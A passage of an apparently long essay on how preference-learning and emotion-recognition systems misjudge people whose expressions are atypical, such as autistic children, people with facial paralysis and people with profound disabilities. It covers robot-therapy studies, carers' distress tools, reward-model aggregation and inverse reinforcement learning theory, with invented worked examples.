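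Five therapists, two from Japan and three from Serbia, watched the recordings and continuously rated each child's valence, arousal (how excited or active the child seemed) and engagement from −1 to +1. Their agreement averaged 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers averaged the ratings of the three therapists who agreed most and treated the result as the correct answer. The table shows how closely the networks' estimates agreed with this average.

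| Rating | Shared network | Personalised network | Children with a significant improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.47 | 0.52 | 24 of 35 |
| Arousal | 0.57 | 0.60 | 23 of 35 |
| Engagement | 0.60 | 0.65 | 31 of 35 |

Personalising the network helped most children a little. The gains were largest for children whom the shared network already read moderately well, and personalising made little difference for those it read worst. Rudovic and colleagues suggest that these children express themselves in especially varied ways and that the network needs more data from each of them.

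The test was also quite easy, because the researchers randomly assigned 40% of each child's data to training and another 40% to testing, all from the same session. The network could therefore train on one moment and be tested on the next, when the child had barely moved. The researchers didn't check whether it could still read the same child a week later.

### New sessions and new children

In *QAMQOR*, Rakhymbayeva, Tungatarova and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of test overstates a program's performance. They filmed 34 autistic children aged 3 to 12, 23 of whom didn't speak, in 187 therapy sessions with a NAO robot. Annotators rated engagement every second on a five-level scale. The researchers trained seven kinds of model to predict the ratings from the positions of points on the child's face, body and hands.

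| Data used for testing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random moments from the same recordings | 42.4% |
| Sessions kept out of training | 30.4% |
| Children kept out of training | 28.5% |

Always guessing the most common level would have been right 30.4% of the time, so the models were practically useless with a new child. Rakhymbayeva and colleagues argue that the gap between the first and last rows shows the potential value of calibrating a model to each child.

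The middle row makes this less certain, because accuracy was hardly better than with new children even though some children in the held-out sessions could also have appeared in the training data. Much of the first row's advantage may therefore come from having seen the same session, including where the child sat that day, rather than from knowing the child. This isn't a clean test of calibration, because the researchers tried to limit how many children appeared in both sets and none of the models had a separate part for each child. But the result raises the possibility that Rudovic and colleagues' personal layers also partly learned the session.

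Both studies found the body more informative than the face, which is encouraging for people whose faces show little. In the 2018 study, however, body data shifted the engagement estimate in opposite directions in Japan and Serbia. The Serbian children also had higher scores for autistic traits, so the difference may not be cultural. Either way, a rule about movement that works for one group can fail for another.

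USC Viterbi's *Robot Tutors Read Children's Emotions As They Learn* (2023) describes another attempt at personalised models, using video that robots recorded in children's homes. In their guidelines for emotion recognition in robot-supported autism therapy, Wrobel, Bartl-Pokorny and colleagues (2026) say that nobody has yet developed a reliable way to recognise autistic children's emotions. They also cite evidence that even qualified therapists struggle to tell what these children feel, which is a problem for any program that learns from therapists' labels.

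### What the labels teach

The 2018 network agreed with the therapists' averaged ratings slightly more than the therapists agreed with one another. Rudovic and colleagues call this a "more consistent and less biased" way to estimate feelings, but add that people may still be better at it. The network may well be more consistent, but the experiment couldn't show that it was less biased, because the only standard was the therapists' ratings. Averaging cancels mistakes that differ between therapists but keeps the ones they share. Leaving out the two therapists who disagreed most could even exclude the only one who had understood the child.

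The therapists worked from a guide that described typical behaviour for each score. It included signs other than facial expressions, such as clapping for happiness, but parts of it could lead even a careful therapist to misjudge an autistic child.

| Score | Behaviour described in the guide | A child it could misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral valence | Alert or attentive, with no obvious sign of emotion | A girl whose pleasure rarely shows |
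| Low arousal | Seems bored or uninterested, for example by looking away | A boy who looks away when he is excited |
| Low engagement | Ignores prompts or walks away from the robot | A girl who is interested but finds the instructions confusing |

Suppose a boy takes part in 100 short activities and enjoys 50 of them. He smiles during 10 of those 50, and looks away and hums during the other 40. When he isn't enjoying himself, he sits still. Therapists who take his smile for pleasure and his looking away for boredom will say that he enjoyed only 10 activities. A personal model that reproduces their labels perfectly will be right about his enjoyment in only 60 of the 100 activities, because it will recognise his humming but classify it as boredom.

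To correct the mistake, the therapist could let him choose after each activity whether to repeat it or move on to something else. If he repeats 36 of the 40 activities during which he hummed, but only 5 of the 50 during which he sat still, a program trained on his choices will learn to treat humming as a sign that he wants more.

This example is invented, and neither robot study measured how often its annotators were wrong. High agreement wouldn't rule out such mistakes. In the 2026 study, three annotators agreed much better (0.83 on a similar scale) than the therapists had in 2018, probably because the levels depended largely on how readily a child followed instructions. A child who complied after two or three repetitions was rated at the middle level, and the researchers named the lowest level "non-compliance". Annotators can count repetitions reliably. But a child may obey promptly without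 enjoying the activity, or ignore the therapist because he is fascinated by the robot's fingers. A preference learner that used these labels would learn what makes children cooperate, which may be quite different from what they like.

In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants labelled their own emotions during written customer-service chats, and annotators then labelled the same messages. Agreement between the two sets of labels was only about 0.21, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Some messages that participants labelled as annoyed looked neutral to the annotators.

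Outsiders can also misread one group more than another. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) looked for the source of such a bias in 1,001 descriptions of emotional events, whose writers had each started from a known emotion. Annotators chose the wrong emotion 27.8% of the time for men and 23.6% for women. The researchers suspect that software learns this bias from its training labels. The study used text, and its writers weren't selected for a disability, so the figures don't show how large the errors would be for autistic children's faces.

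### Recording one person's signs of distress

Carers can draw on months or years of experience with a person, which a therapist watching a video usually lacks. The *Disability Distress Assessment Tool* (2006), or DisDAT, is a form for recording that knowledge. St. Oswald's Hospice developed it with an English health trust for people who can communicate very little because of cognitive impairment or physical illness.

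Items on the form include the person's face, eyes, skin, sounds, speech, habits, posture, sleep and appetite. Carers describe each item in two columns, one for when the person is content and one for when they are distressed. Both columns list the same words, so a carer can circle "smile" under distress or "grimace" under contentment if that is what this person does.

Carers using DisDAT compare what they see now with what they or their colleagues wrote earlier. The tool has no cutoff score for distress. If carers suspect distress, they use a checklist to find a likely cause, treat it and see whether the signs become less frequent or less severe. For example, if a woman starts rocking after meals, the checklist includes stomach problems among the possible causes. If she stops rocking after treatment for indigestion, her carers have some evidence that the rocking was a sign of distress. If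 she doesn't stop, they may have treated the wrong problem, or she may rock because she likes it.

The treatment lets the carers check their own impressions. Without it, they could easily reason in a circle, deciding that she is distressed because she rocks and then recording rocking as a sign of distress. St. Oswald's Hospice (2022) similarly recommends linking signs of distress to known causes, such as constipation or a frightening situation.

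Known events are most useful when nearly everyone would feel the same way about them. A carer can safely assume that constipation is unpleasant, but one who assumes that a birthday party is pleasant could record a man's signs of distress at the noise as signs of happiness. According to the form, a minor issue for one person can be a major one for another.

According to St. Oswald's Hospice, studies of DisDAT found that it identified distress accurately, that carers found it easy to use, and that teams noticed more signs than any one person did. Regnard, Watson and colleagues published the assessment in *Understanding distress in people with severe communication difficulties*. Some of them had helped develop the tool, so independent tests would be valuable. Accuracy is also hard to establish when the person can't say how they feel. Ross and Oliver (2003) discuss doubts about whether anyone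 can report another person's quality of life, since it is so personal.

The hospice's studies also found that signs of distress were not specific to the cause. A man may make the same sound when he is in pain, frightened or hungry. DisDAT can therefore help a new carer notice that something is wrong, but not work out what he wants changed. The current version, St. Oswald's Hospice's *Distress and Discomfort Assessment Tool* (2022), has space on its summary page for known triggers, which may narrow the possible causes.

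### Teaching a program what carers know

INSENSION, an EU-funded project, tried to automate this sort of reading for people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities. CORDIS, the EU's service for research results, describes the aim as interpreting a person's highly individual signals as approval or disapproval. Software could then respond, for example by turning a media player on or off or telling a carer that the person was unhappy.

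The project began with what carers already knew. In *Communication assessment in people with PIMD*, Engelhardt, Krämer and colleagues tested the project's long questionnaire with relatives and support staff of 21 people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities. CORDIS's *Increasing independence and a voice for the profoundly disabled* says that a new carer may need about three months to learn a child's signals at home, and that the system could shorten that time considerably.

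Dovgan, Valič and colleagues (2021), in *Recognition of Behaviour Patterns for People with Profound Intellectual and Multiple Disabilities*, built separate models for two people at a kindergarten. Cameras, microphones and sometimes a wristband recorded them during ordinary activities. For each ten-second period, the program estimated whether the person felt pleasure, displeasure or neither. It combined models trained on labelled recordings with rules that carers suggested. Carers could correct mistakes they noticed, and the program would then retrain.

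The researchers kept each continuous episode of a feeling entirely in either the training or the test data, a fairer test than splitting up random moments. They scored the program by the share of each state it recognised, averaged over the states. The best score for the first person was 62.4%, against 33% for guessing. The best score for the second person was 69.3%, but the recordings of that person apparently included no displeasure, which would leave only two states and raise the score for guessing to 50%. Both scores are probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the best results from 1,280 experiments with different settings.

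Displeasure was rare because carers try to prevent it, and provoking it to collect data would have been unethical. A program trained on people who are well cared for will therefore have few examples of the state that matters most to detect. The carers also found some behaviour hard to label, and the two people didn't always behave consistently. A program trained on carers' labels might still help a substitute carer who has just met the person. But if the regular carers have misunderstood a signal, the substitute will learn their mistake, unless someone has reason to correct it.

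Families can label reactions as they happen, when they know what led up to them. For *ReCANVo* (2023), Johnson, Narain and colleagues collected more than 7,000 sounds from eight people aged 6 to 23 who spoke few or no words. A close family member used a phone app to label each sound with a meaning such as delight, frustration or a request. Families could add up to four labels of their own, and one added "tablet" for a child who made a particular sound to request it.

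Johnson and colleagues call such labels the "closest obtainable ground truth" for people who can't explain their sounds in words. This seems reasonable, but some labels are easier to check than others. If a mother thinks a sound is a request for a drink, she can offer one and see whether her son takes it. Checking whether another sound means delight is harder. The researchers also told families to label only sounds they felt confident about, so the collection leaves out many that puzzled them.

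### Checking signs of happiness against choices

Therapists have also defined signs of happiness for individual autistic children. In *Defining and Measuring Indices of Happiness and Unhappiness in Children*, two boys, Joel and Jack, often smiled and laughed in sessions when they seemed happy, but Jesse and Seth were more likely to jump or run. Most of the children rarely cried, because they first showed unhappiness in other ways, such as flopping or bouncing. *How Might Indices of Happiness Inform Early Intervention Research and Decision Making?* (Carnett, Neely and colleagues, 2022) proposes using such signs to judge whether a therapy is acceptable to the child as well as to the parents.

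But adults could agree perfectly about when Seth jumps and still be wrong that he jumps because he is happy. To find out, they could offer him a choice between an activity that makes him jump and one that doesn't. Suppose they start out thinking it equally likely that jumping is a sign of happiness or of distress. They expect him to choose the jumping activity 80% of the time if it makes him happy and 20% of the time if it distresses him. If he chooses it three times in a row, they can calculate:

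P(happy sign) = 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 98%

Three choices are enough here only because the adults assumed that each one is strong, independent evidence. If Seth always takes whatever is on his right, and the jumping activity is always on that side, his choices don't show whether he likes jumping. The adults should swap the sides and repeat the test on different days. They should also let him refuse both options, because someone forced to pick one may dislike both.

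Choices don't depend on typical facial expressions. A woman with complete facial paralysis could choose by pressing a button, and people with alexithymia may be able to choose without naming a feeling. A preference learner could use such choices to learn what a person's voice, posture or movements mean, then rely on those signals when asking every time would be tiresome. The mouse-tracking researchers similarly trained their models on workers' choices between two answers, although they fitted one model to everybody.

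A choice is still evidence only about the options on offer. If the girl who loves letters is offered a car and a doll, her choice won't show that she prefers letters to both. People also choose things for reasons other than enjoyment, such as habit or a wish to please whoever is asking. Some people can't make a choice that others recognise. The lowest of DisDAT's five communication levels is for a person who can't show likes or dislikes. At that level, carers have to rely on known events and on whether the signs of distress fade when they treat the most likely cause.

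## The mistakes about values that follow from each difference

A preference learner would tend to miss many of the things that a person likes if their pleasure rarely shows. It would tend to make the opposite mistake about someone who smiles at everything, and infer that they like things they don't. The table compares five ways in which reactions or answers can mislead a learner that assumes they are typical.

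| Case | Likely error about values | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak display: the feeling rarely shows | She seems to dislike things she likes, or not to care about them | Not while the learner keeps a typical expression model, because each blank face can add to the mistake. With a model fitted to her, yes, but slowly |
| Unfamiliar display: the feeling shows in a form the learner can't read, such as humming | The learner overlooks a favourite activity, or takes pleasure for boredom and ends it | Only if some of the data show independently what the signal means |
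| Display through another channel: the feeling shows in her voice or hands, but the learner watches her face | Things she loves and things she hates look alike | More film of her face doesn't help. Recording her voice or hands does |
| Display that contradicts the feeling: she smiles out of politeness, or a muscle twitches by itself | She gets more of what she dislikes, or loses something she likes | No. The learner becomes surer of the opposite of the truth |
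| Unreliable self-report: she can't say how she feels | The learner accepts a wrong answer, and may then fit its expression model to it | Asking again doesn't help. Letting her choose between real options may |

A diagnosis doesn't tell you which row applies. Autistic people's faces showed feelings less often in the studies Trevisan pooled, which is weak display. But observers in Sheppard and colleagues' study also misread autistic reactions that looked about as expressive as anyone else's. Alexithymia went with blank faces in children watching films, and with angry and happy expressions that were more alike in Keating and colleagues' recordings. It also makes self-report doubtful. Facial paralysis usually belongs in the third row, but adding a microphone may not be enough. In Bogart and her colleagues' experiment, listeners who saw no face still thought people with severe paralysis felt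 less strongly.

The table leaves out people who simply feel differently about an event, like the woman at the noisy surprise party, because a learner can read their reactions correctly.

### Five neutral faces

Suppose a music player chooses what to play for a woman by watching her face, and it is trying to learn whether she likes jazz. It assumes that she will react as most people do. Her actual reactions are much harder to tell apart. (All the numbers are invented.)

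| | Smile | Neutral | Frown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed, if she likes it | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Assumed, if she dislikes it | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Actual, if she likes it | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Actual, if she dislikes it | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

The player starts out 50% sure that she likes jazz. It plays five pieces and her face stays neutral each time. A neutral face is somewhat more likely from someone who dislikes the music (0.40) than from someone who likes it (0.25), so the player's estimate falls to 38% after one piece and keeps falling:

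P(likes jazz) = 0.25⁵ / (0.25⁵ + 0.40⁵) ≈ 9%

If she does like jazz, more pieces will usually make this worse. A smile would correct the mistake, since the player treats it as seven times likelier from someone who likes the music, and one smile cancels about four neutral faces. But she smiles at only one piece in ten. To find out which effect wins, take the logarithm of how much each reaction favours "likes" over "dislikes", and average over how often she actually reacts that way:

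0.10 × ln(0.70/0.10) + 0.85 × ln(0.25/0.40) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.50) ≈ −0.32

A drift of −0.32 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) means that each piece typically multiplies the odds that she likes jazz by about 0.73. After 20 pieces with two smiles, 17 neutral faces and one frown, the player would put the probability that she likes jazz at about 0.2%. For someone whose face works as the player assumes, the drift would be +1.13 nats, and the player would usually be right within a few pieces.

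The assumed model can be quite wrong without causing this. If she frowned at 5% of the music she likes, the drift would stay positive as long as she smiled at more than about 23% of it. At 30%, the player would still reach the right answer, but it would take about seven times as long as with a typical listener. Below 23%, more listening would make its estimate worse. An engineer who tested the player on people who smile a little less than average might therefore see only slow learning and expect the same for everyone.

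How the player uses its estimates also matters. If she dislikes a kind of music, the drift is −0.60, so after equal numbers of pieces the player will usually rank jazz above music she dislikes, even though it estimates that she dislikes both. That would be good enough for choosing between two records. But if the player has played jazz more than about twice as often as the other music, jazz will tend to score lower. The player could then give its worst score to music that someone has played her for years because she loves it.

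A calibrated player would use her actual figures. Five neutral faces then say very little:

P(likes jazz) = 0.85⁵ / (0.85⁵ + 0.88⁵) ≈ 46%

If she smiled at the next piece, the calibrated player's estimate would rise to 81%, whereas the uncalibrated player's would reach only 40%. Calibration stops the player from drifting towards the wrong answer, but a face that shows little still provides little information. If she likes jazz, the calibrated player needs about 30 pieces to become 95% sure, compared with about three for a typical listener.

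### When expressive people count for more

A learner that serves several people has to combine their reactions. Suppose a day centre tries out music and gardening on nine people, and software scores every smile as +1, every neutral face as 0 and every frown as −1. One woman, whose face shows her feelings the way the software's designers assumed, prefers music. The other eight have faces like the jazz listener's and prefer gardening. These are the average scores for one session of each activity.

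| | Music | Gardening |
|---|---|---|
| One expressive person, who prefers music | 0.65 | −0.40 |
| Eight people whose faces show little, who prefer gardening | −0.64 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Music wins narrowly. The expressive woman's score differs by 1.05 between something she likes and something she dislikes, while each of the others' scores differs by 0.13. She therefore has about eight times as much influence as any of them, though nobody decided that she should. Cui and colleagues could safely average their viewers' reactions to the robot arm, but people at a day centre don't all want the same thing.

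Something similar can happen with written reactions. *WildReward* (2026) describes a system that learns from how people reply to a chatbot. Its scoring instructions reserve the top score, 5, for explicit satisfaction, so a reply from someone who is delighted but never says so can't earn it. "Okay, next question" counts as a 3, unless the scorer adjusts it for the quality of the chatbot's answer.

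*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that fitting one reward model to feedback from many people already combines their preferences, in a rather opaque or flawed way. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example where the resulting ranking is wrong even though most people choose correctly in every pair. A is the best of three options and C is the worst, but the difference between B and C is much easier to notice than the others. The usual statistical model, which gives each option a single score, then ranks B above A.

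One remedy is to estimate each person's preferences separately and combine them by a stated rule, as *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes. Its rules satisfy conditions such as symmetry, which roughly means that it makes no difference who holds which preference. This would help at the day centre, but not immediately. After five neutral faces at each activity, a calibrated learner estimates a 46% chance that a quiet person likes each one. Although the rule gives her preferences equal weight, she won't affect the choice between the activities until the learner has observed her much more.

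If the centre instead rescaled everyone's scores to the same range, a man who hardly minds what he does would count as much as someone who would be miserable indoors, and their faces may not show which of them cares more.

Weighting people by the quality of their feedback could make these mistakes worse. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) objects to plain averaging because it doesn't give the most accurate person the most weight. That objection makes sense when everyone is estimating the same thing, such as whether an answer is correct. But when the question is what each person wants, someone who is hard to read has as much at stake as anyone else, and lowering her weight penalizes her for the software's difficulty in reading her.

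### Why reactions can't fix both the values and the expression model

The calibrated player couldn't have worked out its figures from her reactions alone, however long it watched her.

A boy might always hum during videos of trains and sit still during cartoons. He may like trains and hum when he is pleased. He may like cartoons and hum when he is annoyed. Or he may not care about either, and trains just make him hum. All three explanations predict what he does, so showing him more videos wouldn't help to choose between them.

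Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this for inverse reinforcement learning, the field that tries to work out what people want from what they do. They describe a person as having a reward function R, which scores what she does in each situation by how much she wants it, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observations wouldn't reveal which reward function is hers. Whatever the observer then does on her behalf, some reward function that fits everything he has seen makes it at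 least half as bad as the worst mistake he could have made.

An expression model connects what someone wants with the reactions an observer sees, just as a planner connects what someone wants with their actions. The theorem's argument therefore applies to reactions too, because it needs only two unknowns and one observation that depends on both. This is true even though the theorem isn't about faces and nobody chooses to blush in order to get something.

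The usual response to such a difficulty is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that preferring the shortest program doesn't help. If both halves of any explanation are reversed, the person wants the opposite and acts to get the opposite of what she wants, so her behaviour is unchanged. The program is longer by only one short instruction. In the boy's case, "likes cartoons and hums when annoyed" is about as simple as "likes trains and hums when pleased".

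Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some absurd explanations of a person's behavior are among the simplest available. One is that she wants nothing and merely behaves in a certain way, and another is that she wants exactly whatever she does. They argued, but didn't prove, that the explanation a sensible person would accept is more complicated, because it has to include many detailed facts about human bias. The results assume that explanations are written in a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

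People evidently do work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation, which the paper calls normative assumptions. "People smile when they get what they want" works like one. It is a good assumption about most people, and it helps us choose between explanations that fit their reactions equally well. With the jazz listener, it leads us to choose the wrong explanation, and her reactions alone wouldn't prove the assumption wrong.

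Armstrong's blog post *normative assumptions regret* tries out another assumption, that people's expressions of regret are sincere. Someone receives either a sword or an iPhone, then says he is happy with the sword or unhappy with the iPhone. If he is sincere, he prefers the sword. But his sincerity depends on the situation, such as whether he is talking to a fond but formal relative who has just given him the present. A learner would need a complicated account of when to believe him, which again requires deciding what is noise and what is a value.

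For the people discussed here, a learner should use what a person says or chooses to work out what her face means. A companion post, *Normative assumptions*, suggests the reverse order, which is to train a program to recognise people's main emotions first, then use these to interpret what people say about their values. The program needn't be perfect, since people aren't either, though they do better than chance. But on one measure, observers did no better than chance when autistic participants had received compliments. A learner that starts with misread emotions may discount a true answer because it doesn't match the face.

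### How much does a slightly wrong model matter?

Every expression model will be somewhat wrong, so a learner's designers need to know how much error they can tolerate. Research on learning from actions gives conflicting answers. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded that when behaviour departs even very mildly from the standard models, the inferred reward can be badly wrong. Their longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of such departures, except possibly in very narrow settings.

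Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They could also construct cases in which a tiny error in the model leads to a huge error about what someone wants, but only by altering the person's behaviour at exactly the points the learner happened to observe. Under milder conditions, they proved a limit:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average mismatch between the true and assumed behaviour

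Halving the mismatch then halves the largest possible error, so every improvement in the model would be worthwhile. Simulations and data from people playing the computer game Lunar Lander supported this.

The proof's conditions give less reassurance for faces. The number c reflects how sharply behaviour distinguishes one set of wants from another. If a woman's face hardly changes with what she wants, c is close to zero and the limit is too high to be useful. For a completely still face, there is no limit. The proof also requires, roughly, that if an action becomes less likely as someone wants a thing more, it doesn't become more likely again as she wants it even more. A child's face might break this requirement by being blank when a toy bores her, smiling when it amuses her, and blank again when it absorbs her. The mostly neutral faces in Jacques and colleagues' play sessions suggest that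 this is plausible. Hong and colleagues also assume that the true reward can be identified, which Armstrong and Mindermann dispute.

A learner may do the most harm when it is wrong about what a person can do. Steinhardt and Evans warn in a blog post that an observer who wrongly thinks someone can take an action may conclude that she strongly prefers not to. In the same way, a learner watching a woman who can't smile because of Moebius syndrome would treat her as choosing not to. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines errors about which options a person had, and Skalse and Abate report that in some cases the effects can be catastrophic. Steinhardt and Evans also ask whether a reflex, such as hitting back when attacked, reveals anything about values. If a program takes its labels from ready-made recognition software, those labels determine whether a reflex, or an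 involuntary twitch after facial palsy, counts as evidence of values, without anyone having considered whether it should.

They give an example with the same pattern as the five neutral faces. Alice has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last day. A learner that assumes she is rational, apart from random slips, becomes very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the paper. A learner that sees the same behavior but allows for procrastination never becomes that confident.

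A learner can also predict a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about her values. A person might spend 99 days on dull work to reach a goal on the hundredth, and a learner that thinks she enjoys dull work will predict her correctly 99% of the time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows formally that a model with a wrong assumption can fit behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong, although some of its predictions about new situations remain correct. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* recommends judging a model by how well it predicts across many different situations. For the jazz listener, the test should be whether the player can predict which record she would pick up, because predicting her next neutral face is easy and doesn't show that the player knows what she likes.

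In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that irrational behaviour sometimes hinders a learner and sometimes helps it, but that wrong assumptions about the kind of person it is observing do far more damage than the irrationality itself. By analogy, a learner that knows what hand-flapping means may read a woman who flaps her hands when pleased as easily as one who smiles, or more easily.

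### Would more channels, personal data and questions be enough?

A designer might reply that no sensible learner would rely on one camera and one model of everybody. It could listen as well as watch, adapt to each user, ask when in doubt and otherwise leave things alone. This is a good answer to much of the argument so far, because the impossibility result applies to a learner that observes only behaviour and makes no assumptions. Each of these measures could give the learner something more to work with, though how much depends on the person.

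**More channels** help when at least one shows the feeling in a way the learner can interpret. *MAVRL* (2026) combined several kinds of feedback and got more accurate and robust estimates of reward, but it used simulated environments and computer-generated feedback, and its limitations section leaves systematic human bias to later work. If an autistic man's face, voice and posture all differ from what the learner expects, all three may lead the learner to the same mistake. The same can happen when a person with alexithymia has a blank face and says "it's fine".

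Personal data help when they include independent evidence of what the person wants. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, studied a similar problem with choices between two chatbot answers. Their model estimates how good an answer is on average and how much opinions of it vary. Doubling all the averages and all the spreads leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so choices alone can't determine the scale. They proved that two further judgements of each answer, whether it meets a low standard and whether it meets a high one, are enough to determine both the average and the spread.

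Faces have the same ambiguity, because a strong feeling on an inexpressive face can look like a weak feeling on an expressive one. A carer might resolve it by watching how the woman reacts to a few events whose effect on her is already known, such as a favourite meal and a painful injection. But the carer's reading will be only as good as those reference points. Fang and colleagues took their reference points from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. Rudovic and colleagues took theirs from therapists, so their personalised network may have learned the therapists' mistakes.

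**Questions and choices** are the best remedy for people who can answer or choose, but much depends on how a learner combines the answer with what it has already inferred. Suppose the music player has misread the woman's face five times and now puts the chance that she likes jazz at 9%. It asks her, and she says yes. If it assumes that people answer correctly 90% of the time, its estimate rises only to 46%, because the five misread faces still outweigh her answer.

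Xing points out that choices also need interpreting, because someone who picks each of two options about half the time may be indifferent, or may care a lot but find the difference hard to detect. Her choices depend only on the product of her sensitivity and the size of the difference. In data from 25 people who made 31,854 judgements about tilted bars, sensitivity varied sixfold between people. The number of choices a learner needs grows with the inverse square of sensitivity, so the least sensitive person would have to make roughly 36 times as many as the most sensitive. Response times provided some of the missing information, as people took an average of 2.2 seconds when the options were equally good and 1.4 when they differed most. But a learner would need to calibrate response times too, because someone who is slow to press a button would otherwise look undecided.

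**Abstaining** means drawing no conclusion when the evidence is poor, as Jacques and colleagues' coders did when they marked an expression "unknown". A program usually abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. A threshold of 90% would not make the uncalibrated music player abstain, because it is 91% confident that the woman dislikes jazz.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found the same kind of failure in real classifiers. Letting the programs abstain when unsure improved average accuracy on all five collections of photographs, X-rays and text, but it usually helped the groups that the programs already served well. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. In a test of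 recognising hair colour, abstaining more often lowered accuracy for the worst-served group, because the program was most confident about the people it got wrong.

Training the programs to be equally accurate for every group before they abstained largely solved this, but it required knowing which group each training example belonged to. For reactions, that would mean collecting diagnoses, and even people with the same diagnosis, such as autism, differ a good deal from one another. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that when a program is uncertain mostly about under-represented groups, abstaining can widen the gap between groups. A service that abstained whenever it couldn't read a face might work well for most people but hardly at all for someone with facial paralysis.

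### When a learner should abstain or ask

A better rule is to abstain when the reactions don't fit the expression model, whatever the learner's confidence. The music player's model gave five neutral faces in a row a probability of 0.1% for someone who likes jazz and 1% for someone who doesn't. The player inferred a dislike of jazz because the second figure was larger. But both were small enough to suggest that something was wrong with the model, so the player should have abstained.

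Suppose the player had started with a 5% chance that the woman's face works the way it really does. After the five neutral faces, that chance rises to 82%, and the player's estimate that she likes jazz is 39% instead of 9%. If she then says that she likes it, the estimate rises to 85%. A small initial doubt about the expression model is enough for her answer to change the estimate substantially. But the designers have to include roughly the right alternative, and the example of the boy with the train videos shows why the player couldn't have discovered what her expressions meant from reactions alone.

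Once the learner detects that its model may be wrong, it should ask about whatever it can't explain. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot works out which parts of a person's teaching left her wishes unclear, then asks her to choose between movements to clarify them. A music player could similarly ask the woman to choose between two records. It should ask only when her answer could change what it does, since she may tire of the questions.

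Some people can neither answer nor choose in a way that others recognise. A learner that abstains from judging what such a person likes must still either play something or play nothing, and silence isn't neutral for someone who loves music. It should at least avoid dropping something just because the person's face stays blank. If it wrongly stops playing jazz, it will get no more of the person's reactions to jazz, including the occasional smile, and so will have no evidence to correct the mistake.
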